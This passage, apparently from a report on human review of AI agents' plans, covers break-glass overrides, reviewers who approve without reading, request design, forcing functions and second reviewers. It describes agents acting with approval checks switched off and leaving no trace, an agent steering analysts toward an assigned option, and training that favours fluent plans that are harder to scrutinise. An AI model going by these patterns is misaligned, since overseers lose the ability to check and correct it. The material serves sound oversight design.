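Here 90 plans, or 18%, ran without a fresh approval. If harmful plans were as common among them as among the rest, a checkpoint that caught 60% of the harmful plans reaching it would stop only 49% of all harmful plans. The company should start with the 12 plans that ran with the checks off, because nobody set limits for them. It should find out who ran them and why, then either prevent such runs or grant a proper exception.

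The systems that agents change, such as the database, must record the log themselves, because an agent running with the checks off may leave no trace in the approval service. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs of what agents do, so logging may be easier to introduce than tighter limits.

### An override for emergencies

Waiting for approval sometimes does more damage than acting without it. Suppose the ordering program starts saving wrong addresses in the new table at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The engineer on duty wants an agent to switch the program back to the old table, but the administrator and her deputy do not answer. If the company has no official way to act without their approval, the engineer may use a shared password, and then nobody will know exactly what happened.

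An emergency override, which engineers often call a break-glass procedure, gives a person temporary permission to act without the usual approval. At the example company it could work as follows:

1. The engineer logs in with a personal passkey, names the action and writes down the reason. The agent cannot start an override or fill in the form.
2. The service immediately alerts the administrator, her manager and the security team. The engineer cannot turn off the alert.
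3. The service gives the executor permission to switch that one program back, for 30 minutes.
4. The permission ends by itself, even if the engineer forgets about it or the work is unfinished. More time requires a new request and a new alert.
5. On the next working day, someone who was not involved compares the database log with the stated reason.

The earlier cost formula can help the company decide which emergencies qualify. Suppose waiting until 8 a.m. would cost $2,000 an hour, or $12,000 in total. Rushed work is more likely to go wrong, so assume a 10% chance of harm instead of 2%. With the earlier figures for losses, monitoring and a 60% catch rate, giving up the review costs $840 on average, so acting at once is clearly better. If the fault cost only $100 an hour, it would be better to wait, because waiting would cost $600.

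Some actions should remain prohibited even under an emergency override. The example company forbids agents to delete all backups, even in an emergency. Permanently deleting a table is rarely urgent, because renaming it or cutting off access to it usually has the same immediate effect.

As with an envelope, the time limit must not leave a switch half finished. The executor should not start a step it cannot finish in the time left, and should keep permission to reverse a step it has already started.

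Staff will use the override for ordinary work if normal approval is too slow. One interviewee described skipping review altogether three hours before a deadline. A missed deadline can be expensive, but the company should decide in advance whether it counts as an emergency. If most overrides happen on weekday afternoons while plans wait in the queue, the company needs another reviewer more than a stricter form.

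The person who checks the override afterwards should not record it as an approval, because the action has already run. The record should give the reason for the override, the changes actually made, any damage, and what would have made the override unnecessary. In the example, it might have been unnecessary if a second deputy had been on call at weekends, or if the agent had been allowed to switch a program back whenever the new table contained wrong addresses.

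## Why reviewers approve without examining the request

The example company could send every plan through its checkpoint without exception and still lose its billing data if the administrator clicks Approve without checking what else reads the old table. Recent experiments give some idea of how often reviewers miss a harmful request, and older research on warnings, baggage screening and automation helps explain why.

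### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

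Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. This is the 14% used in the cost formula earlier. Anthropic's machine review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Machine review blocked | Machine review allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

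The testers refused about 15% of the commands that machine review blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both a tester and machine review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few requests left over after machine review might examine them more carefully than these testers did, but the experiment did not test this.

Testers also did worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Machine review's refusal rate stayed the same.

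### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells machine review, the alternative to human review, and published these results to explain why it was making that the default. Its post does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether a competent developer would have recognised them, or whether they were mostly the kind that the machine review was built to block.

The post also gives no false rejection rate for the testers or the software, and software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. This suggests that machine review does not block constantly, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

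The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Someone who believes the environment is disposable may see no reason to refuse a command that wipes it. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The true refusal rate for a database administrator could be well above 13.6%. However, more than half of the testers who approved would have had to refuse for the group to reach the 60% assumed for the careful reviewer in the example.

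Willison, commenting the day after the post appeared, readily believed that people stop reading repeated requests. He pointed out that machine review still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

The closest comparisons come from studies with different tasks. In Yan's experiment, the group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the overreach. Those requests concerned everyday matters that anyone can understand, whereas a dangerous command may look much like a safe one. How much reviewers catch probably depends a good deal on how easily they can see what a request would do.

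The 3% rejection rate mentioned earlier means that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex but concedes that most requests are probably safe, in which case 97% may be the right approval rate.

The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers examined the requests, as the example of the 500 plans showed. The experiment avoids this problem because the correct answer to one request per tester was known in advance. Of the 1,053 testers, 910 got that request wrong.

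Some of the 910 may have read the command carefully without understanding it. The decline over the session is better evidence of carelessness, since people do not forget what a command means while they work. But testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked faster than the others from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared.

### Checks that could not reveal the error

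People can also spend time on a review and still learn nothing about the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge as they worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

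One task was to add up what each club member owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants found and repaired the silent defect in 28 of the 71 usable cases, or 39%. The researchers traced what happened in the other 43:

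| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to repair it | 4 |

Only six of the failures involved no extra checking. In more than half, the participant did something that would look like a review in a log but was unlikely to reveal the defect. The administrator could make the same mistake with the address plan by reading all four steps and asking the agent whether any other program uses the old table. The agent would probably say no, because its search missed the billing program.

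Participants had little idea when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the hardest task, the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Only one of the 12 participants given this defect found it, yet the group's average confidence was 4.08. Average confidence was 4.50 for the refund defect, which nine of 12 participants found.

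Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. Sixteen people found one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they found the defect. The ratings were less useful for comparing different people, since someone who always rates themselves highly isn't necessarily more careful.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is a weak result. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their first solutions had done. They checked no more often than before but recognised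 the defect more often. Practice may account for part of the improvement.

These participants reviewed finished code, and a person approving a plan has even less to test. The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and one participant said the stakes were too low to justify more effort. Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the six defects, so the average of 39% mostly reflects which defects the researchers chose.

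### Repetition and rarity

Repeated warnings lose their effect even on people who know the warnings matter. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people's responses to computer warnings over five days. Attention fell as the same warnings were repeated and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week experiment on mobile phones, people also became less likely to heed warnings about risky app permissions. Changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline.

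This process, called habituation, is consistent with the drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers. It does not explain why 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, unless they already had the habit from their daily work. If a company's reviewers performed like these testers, keeping every session short would raise the catch rate only to about 17%.

Dangerous requests are also rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in crowded images that resembled baggage X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, participants missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. When tools were rare, participants gave up sooner, often before an average search would have found one.

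Part of this effect may come from responding too quickly rather than failing to see the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), participants could correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. People who had pressed "no target" many times in a row had apparently pressed it again before they could stop themselves. Later experiments by Wolfe's group with more difficult images still found many misses when participants could correct themselves, so hasty responses and failures to see the target probably both contribute.

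Ten of the example company's 500 monthly plans are harmful, so the administrator meets one about every two working days. Someone who approves individual commands may go far longer without seeing a dangerous one. Reviewers have the same incentive to stop early as people searching images. Each search that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile, and a reviewer who stops early will nearly always turn out to have approved a harmless plan. The percentages from image searches don't carry over to plans, though, because recognising a tool in a picture is different from working out what a deletion will break.

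### Deferring to the agent

An approval request usually arrives with the agent's reasons for it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who delegate work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts trained to infer causes from data. The analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to continue it.

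The task included four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its option, and the analysts did not know that it had an assigned preference. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

Forming an opinion first only partly protected analysts from an AI agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, and in 6% when it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

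The analysts may not have done anything wrong. As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, both options were reasonable, and accepting a good argument for one of them does not mean giving up one's judgement. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was also smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant in the main analysis. The recommendation was tied more closely to the numerical results and a threshold set for the programme.

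The agent may even have helped. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison is not fair.

Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice more closely resemble the review of a harmful plan. TecnoAndroid describes five by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which a total of 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say they did not know. Participants who saw the AI's deliberately wrong suggestions admitted ignorance much less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly, so low stakes are less likely to be the whole explanation. However, the participants were not professionals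 approving work in their own field.

The first address plan combines features of both studies. The agent that wrote it sincerely treats the old table as unused and can give a coherent case for deleting it. The administrator has to doubt an explanation with no visible mistake before she adopts it as her own view.

### Too little time

Agents produce work faster than people can read it. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic's study of its own workforce estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced that day. In the staff's sessions with Claude, agents spent 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. Someone who sees several agents idle has an obvious reason to answer quickly.

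*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments on time pressure in simulated luggage screening. Participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, while others had advice from an automatic system. When the advice came before the inspection, less time led to worse decisions with or without the system. When it came after the inspection, time pressure worsened decisions only for those who worked alone.

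Automatic advice can therefore make up for some of the lost time if its source is likely to be right. A reviewer under pressure who relies on the planning agent's own explanation has no such second source.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Participants who found a defect also had to repair it, which takes time, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have prevented the failures. More time helps a reviewer who knows what to look for, but many of those who missed the defect might have spent it rerunning the same example.

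### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer who knows what to look for can lose that knowledge over several years of approving requests. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that industrial automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them to handle the rare failures that demand the most skill. If an agent writes all the database plans, the administrator no longer traces which programs use which tables, and after some years she may not know where to look for a missing one.

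Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, and tired reviewers tend to approve plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, training will produce more plans of that kind, which are harder to examine critically. This can happen without any developer intending it if approvals stop reflecting whether the plans are good.

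Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges a document, while someone supervising an agent has to keep track of a series of actions as they happen. They also cite users who report trouble staying attentive, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether experienced reviewers catch fewer errors than they used to.

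In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could have caused some of the drop.

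The coding study supports only part of the argument. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, which suggests that skill matters, although one group had only seven people and the other six. But participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did. This does not prove that skills last, because a study that tests 36 people once each could easily miss a slow decline. It is plausible that approving agents' work erodes a reviewer's judgement, and the colonoscopy figures are a good reason to watch for this effect, but it has not been established.

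### Denials signed in batches at Cigna

The individuals described so far could in principle have looked harder, but an organisation can also arrange the work so that nobody has time to look. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported such a case for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or procedure on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system prepared a denial, and a company doctor signed it. Here the harmful request is an undeserved denial, and the doctor's signature is the approval. According to ProPublica, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor signed about 60,000 denials in one month. A former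 Cigna doctor said the doctors signed 50 at a time without opening the patients' files.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Even one minute per claim would have taken 5,000 hours, the full working time of about 14 doctors for those two months. A doctor who wanted to read every file could not have kept up, so fatigue and habit aren't needed to explain why files went unread.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for certain routine procedures, and that reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. The patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna also said that PxDx is simple sorting software and does not use AI.

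If the sorting is reliable, a doctor may have little to add to each case, but the decision then comes from a standing rule, and the signature falsely implies that a doctor has considered the patient. If the sorting is unreliable, a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds will not correct it. Appeals are a poor way to find out whether the sorting is reliable, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to documents that ProPublica obtained.

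Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 and asked to represent others whose claims the system had denied. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let the rest continue. The court was deciding whether the complaint was legally sufficient and made no finding on how carefully the doctors had reviewed the claims.

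## Designing the review and choosing the reviewer

A company that wants its reviewers to examine requests can change what reviewers see, what they have to do before approving, and who reviews the requests. Each change takes time or money, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### What the request shows

Sixty days after the agent renamed the old address table, the database administrator has to decide whether to delete it permanently. A poor request might read:

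> The address migration is complete and fully verified. The leftover table is no longer needed. OK to delete it?

The reviewer can't tell from this message which table or database is involved, or what was "verified" and by whom. "Leftover" is an assumption, and she has to decide whether it is true. She can either trust the agent or investigate for herself, and with a full queue she will probably trust the agent.

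A good request for the same step gives her facts that she can check:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Old address table, number 4417, in the live customer database | Stored request |
| Present state | 9,400 rows; renamed 60 days ago; two billing runs completed since | Database |
| Exact change | Permanently delete the table and all its rows | Stored request |
| Recent use | No successful reads; one failed attempt under the old name, by the customer mailing program, 12 days ago | Database log |
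| Reversible? | No; keeping the table costs about $3 a month | Company's list of actions |
| Not known | Whether a program that runs less than once every 60 days needs the table | Company's list of actions |
| Agent's reason | "Nothing uses this table any more" | Agent, unchecked |

The failed attempt casts doubt on the agent's reason. The mailing program may still need the table, so she should find out before she approves. She should also ask about yearly jobs, such as tax statements, because of the "not known" field. Refusing costs only $3 a month, so she can take her time.

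The approval service should fetch the current state when the reviewer opens the request, because a count from Monday may be wrong by Wednesday. The agent should not fill in the "not known" field. Its search for the first address plan missed the billing program, so it could not have listed that program as a gap. The company can write the field's text in advance for each kind of action, based on what its logs do not cover.

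The fields a reviewer needs depend on the action. Gervais proposes that before an agent sends a confidential file to an outside adviser, the employee should see which file it will send, who will receive it, what access the recipient will get and whether that access is temporary. The agent may add its own explanation, but it must not be able to change these details.

AWS warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. It recommends storing all of this and arranging it so that the main factors stand out. However, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, explanations can make people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. The paper cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the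 answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The agent's reasoning should therefore come last, and each fact should link to the query or log behind it so that the administrator can check it in seconds.

AWS does not report whether its advice improves decisions. In the user studies of agent records described earlier, a clearer display made people faster and more confident but not noticeably more accurate. A good request helps the administrator find a fault only if she looks for one. Designing such requests also takes development time, since someone has to define the fields for every kind of action. This is easier for a company with a dozen kinds of action than for one whose agents use hundreds of tools.

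### Making the reviewer think first

A reviewer can approve even a good request at a glance. To prevent this, designers sometimes add a cognitive forcing function, an interruption at the moment of decision that makes it harder to answer without thinking. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested answers and gave reasons for them. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

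Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first and then revise it if they wished, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear. A further condition had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
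| **AI wrong:** chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** copied the AI's choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| **AI wrong:** got both removal and replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All questions:** chose the right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people given forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI. The share who copied the AI's complete decision, including the replacement, fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant.

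Forcing did not change overall accuracy. Since it helped when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, and the published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on correct suggestions. At a checkpoint, the equivalent would be a higher false rejection rate.

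Buçinca and colleagues write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, though the average ratings show a milder dislike. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also trusted the AI less and were less keen to use the system, but these differences were not significant. People who trusted the AI more and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company should not choose a review screen by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

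Forcing also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. Among those who enjoy it, the share who got the whole decision right despite the AI's error rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose by only a few percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Both groups improved at finding the right ingredient.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best. In the waiting design, people saw the suggestion only after 30 seconds, which gave them time to form their own view. An Approve button that stays grey for 30 seconds while the agent's recommendation is on the screen is a different design, and the administrator may not spend that time reviewing the recommendation.

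### What later experiments found

People judge better when they record their judgement before seeing the AI's, but they may not stick to it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate the probability of a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave its own assessment, which contradicted the statements in the last of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

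The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% ended with the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, who had confirmed or changed the same assessment. The difference was not significant. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first ended with the AI's verdict, while 32 ended with the right one and 32 with "medium". A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases had a similar result. In the three cases where the AI was wrong, 31% of those who judged first got all three final decisions right, compared with 30% of the others.

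A company can keep the benefit of the reviewer's first judgement by not letting her overwrite it. If the administrator sees the facts about the table and records "do not delete", then reads the agent's reason and changes her mind, the software should keep both answers and send the request to someone else. Agudo and colleagues similarly recommend that an outside auditor or a committee settle disagreements between a person and an AI. The reviewer should also have a "not sure" button that sends the request to a colleague, because without it, someone who would have chosen "medium" might choose Approve.

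People can also keep their own answer and add the AI's to it. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues studied 34 people who used a language model to write example answers to employees' questions, based on a reference document (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024). One forcing design had participants come up with an answer before they saw the model's. Forcing improved overall answer quality, but it did not significantly reduce the damage from text the model had made up. Some participants attached the model's answer to their own correct one even when the two conflicted. The administrator could likewise write "check the mailing program first" in a comment box and then click Approve. An approval with a condition like that should count as a refusal until someone has met the condition.

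The best evidence on questions about a plan is the writing experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, but it is weaker than their summary suggests. Three of the five plans contained a fault, such as a missing step. People who were asked about the plan's assumptions overlooked fewer faults than people who were asked the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group also ended with 45 people, compared with 60 in the group without a question. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such differences in group size to people dropping out, so those who stayed may have been more patient.

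A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, contradicts the simple averages. The odds of correct feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as without any question. This analysis also reverses which tasks were difficult, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If they did, the analysis would favour the assumptions question.

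*AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments. Together, these results make forcing worth trying where errors have serious consequences, but a company can't assume it will work.

### A question before the deletion

The company could ask the administrator, before she sees the agent's reason, "Which program would fail first if this table were gone, and how did you check?" In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, no answer could be wrong. This question is harder to answer without looking, and a colleague can later check the answer against the log. If the same question appears 100 times a month, the administrator may start pasting in "none, checked log", so the company should vary the wording and limit the question to irreversible steps.

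The earlier cost figures show how much the question must raise the catch rate to justify its cost. Two minutes of the administrator's time cost about $2.70. If the question also made her refuse another 5% of acceptable plans, similar to the loss on correct suggestions in the meal experiment, that would add about $5 per plan, for a total of about $7.70. For a plan that ends in a permanent deletion, each percentage point of catch rate is worth $10, so a one-point increase would cover the cost. For a recoverable plan, a point is worth only $2.80, so the increase would have to be almost three points.

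With 100 deletion decisions a month, the question takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the company asked it for all 500 plans, it would take almost 17 hours, and the administrator might have to cut the reviews short.

### Number matching

A simpler kind of unexamined approval occurs in login systems. After someone enters a password, the account owner may get a prompt on their phone to approve the login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger this prompt repeatedly until the owner taps Approve out of habit or just to stop the prompts.

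With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the owner has to type into the phone. If an attacker started the login, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the owner can't enter it by reflex and has only a one in a hundred chance of guessing a two-digit number. An attacker can still call the owner, pretend to be from technical support and read out the number.

Requiring the owner to type the number matters because an owner who only has to tap to approve can let an attacker in by reflex. Gervais notes that NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare two codes and then approve, because they may approve without comparing them.

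A company can use the method for its approvals by having the administrator type the table's number, 4417, before she can approve the deletion. This prevents her from approving twenty requests with one click, or from approving the wrong request because two windows look alike. It adds a few seconds per request.

Typing the number protects the administrator less than it protects an account owner, however. The owner doesn't have the number when a login is fraudulent, but the administrator always has it because it is part of the request on her screen. Copying it shows that she looked at that field, but she may have ignored the failed read three rows below. She could have typed the right table number for the first address plan too, and billing would still have failed.

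The company could instead require her to enter a fact that isn't in the request, such as the date of the table's last failed read, which she would have to look up in the database log. She would still have to work out what the failed read means, and entering the date does not prove that she has.

### Who should review

The administrator knows the database, but someone in finance is more likely to know that the yearly tax statements use old addresses. The company should choose a reviewer who understands what could go wrong, which may involve more than the system the agent changes. The reviewer's skill probably matters a good deal too. The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests this, since it found a gap between advanced programmers and beginners.

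Mitchell and colleagues recommend reviewers who have the expertise to judge the agent's work, do not benefit from its approval, and have no targets that reward volume. They also suggest that reviewers take compulsory breaks, share long or high-stakes tasks with others, and regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep up their skills. These proposals draw on research into automation and human error, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who approve agents' plans.

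Independent reviewers are hard to find in a small company. An administrator whose manager has promised to finish the address project by Friday has a reason to approve the plan, even though she gains nothing herself. A reviewer from another department has less reason to approve it but may know less about the database. The company could accept the administrator's judgement for most plans, and for permanent deletions it could ask someone whose department would be harmed by a mistake.

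Reviewers also need enough authority to refuse, and refusing should not be more work than approving. RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia, estimates the risk that prisoners will reoffend. According to Agudo and colleagues, if an official changes its estimate, a different person must validate the change. Officials disagreed with the system only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the people it classified as high risk went on to reoffend. The extra step may not explain the low rate of disagreement, since officials probably did not know how often the system was wrong. But requiring an extra signature only for disagreement gives busy reviewers a reason to agree.

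At the example company, a refusal should therefore stand until a named manager overrules it in writing. The administrator should have to give a short reason, so that the agent can revise the plan, but she should not have to prove that the plan is harmful. If she suspects that a yearly job needs the table, the requester should have to find out whether it does.

A company can undo all this with one badly chosen target. If it judges the administrator by how many plans she clears in a day, each careful review lowers her score. It should not reward refusals either, since she could then gain by rejecting good plans. It should treat long waits as a sign that it has too few reviewers, and count time spent on plans that turn out to be harmless as normal work, because 490 of the 500 plans are harmless.

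### What a second reviewer adds

For the riskiest steps, the company could require two people to approve. If each catches 60% of harmful plans and their misses are independent, both miss 16% of harmful plans (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%.

Two reviewers' misses are rarely independent, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose easy and hard faults are equally common, and each reviewer catches 90% of the harmful plans with an easy fault and 30% of those with a hard one. Each reviewer catches 60% on average. Together they catch 99% of the plans with easy faults but only 51% of those with hard ones, or 75% overall, even if they never confer. Two people who read the same incomplete request are also likely to miss the same thing.

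A second reviewer can make the first one less careful as well, because each expects the other to notice any problem. The rules for handling a refusal matter even more:

| Situation | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|
| Misses are independent, and either reviewer can stop the plan | 84% |
| Half the faults are easy and half are hard | 75% |
| Each reviewer relaxes and catches only 45% | 70% |
| The second reviewer misses everything the first one missed | 60% |
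| After a refusal, the requester can ask the other reviewer instead | 36% |

In the last case, the plan stops only if both people refuse it, so the second reviewer makes the checkpoint worse. A company can create this situation by accident if its software sends a resubmitted plan to whoever is free, so an unchanged plan should go back to the person who refused it.

A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If two reviewers each independently refuse 10% of acceptable plans, together they refuse 19%. With the earlier figures, the second review costs about $39 per plan: $20 for time, $10 for delay and about $9 for the extra false rejections. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 75% averts another $150 in losses on a plan with a permanent deletion, but only $42 on a recoverable plan. If the second reviewer raises the catch rate by only five points, the losses averted fall to $50 and $14. The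 company should therefore reserve the second review for permanent deletions and similar steps.

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies that compared double with single checking did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

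In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021), observers watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses usually double-checked when the rules required it, but the second check was rarely independent. Typically, the first nurse shared the expected answer with the second, such as the calculated dose. For drugs that required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked voluntarily, but those nurses may have been more careful in general.

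A second approver who can see that the administrator has already approved is in the same position as the second nurse, so the software should hide the first decision until the second person has recorded their own. Giving the second reviewer a different job would help even more. The administrator could examine the database log while someone in finance compares the table with the calendar of yearly jobs. They would then be less likely to miss the same fault, though each would also be less likely to catch what the other overlooked.

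### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Some organisations will have to meet legal requirements for their reviewers. The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
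- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

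Most of Article 14 does not require a checkpoint. A bank could comply by giving staff the means to monitor and reverse decisions, without a person approving each one beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The two checks must therefore be independent, which the nurses' checks usually were not. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which could remove it from some of the uses where a false match does the most harm.

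These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. An agent that tidies up a customer database would normally not count as high-risk.

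Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can do it at each decision. For example, a provider could try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but a reviewer who knows about the bias can still give in to it. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnostic accuracy more than teaching them about such errors in advance. Later experiments had mixed results, so a company should treat forcing as one way to comply and check whether it works on its own reviewers.

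### Green's objection

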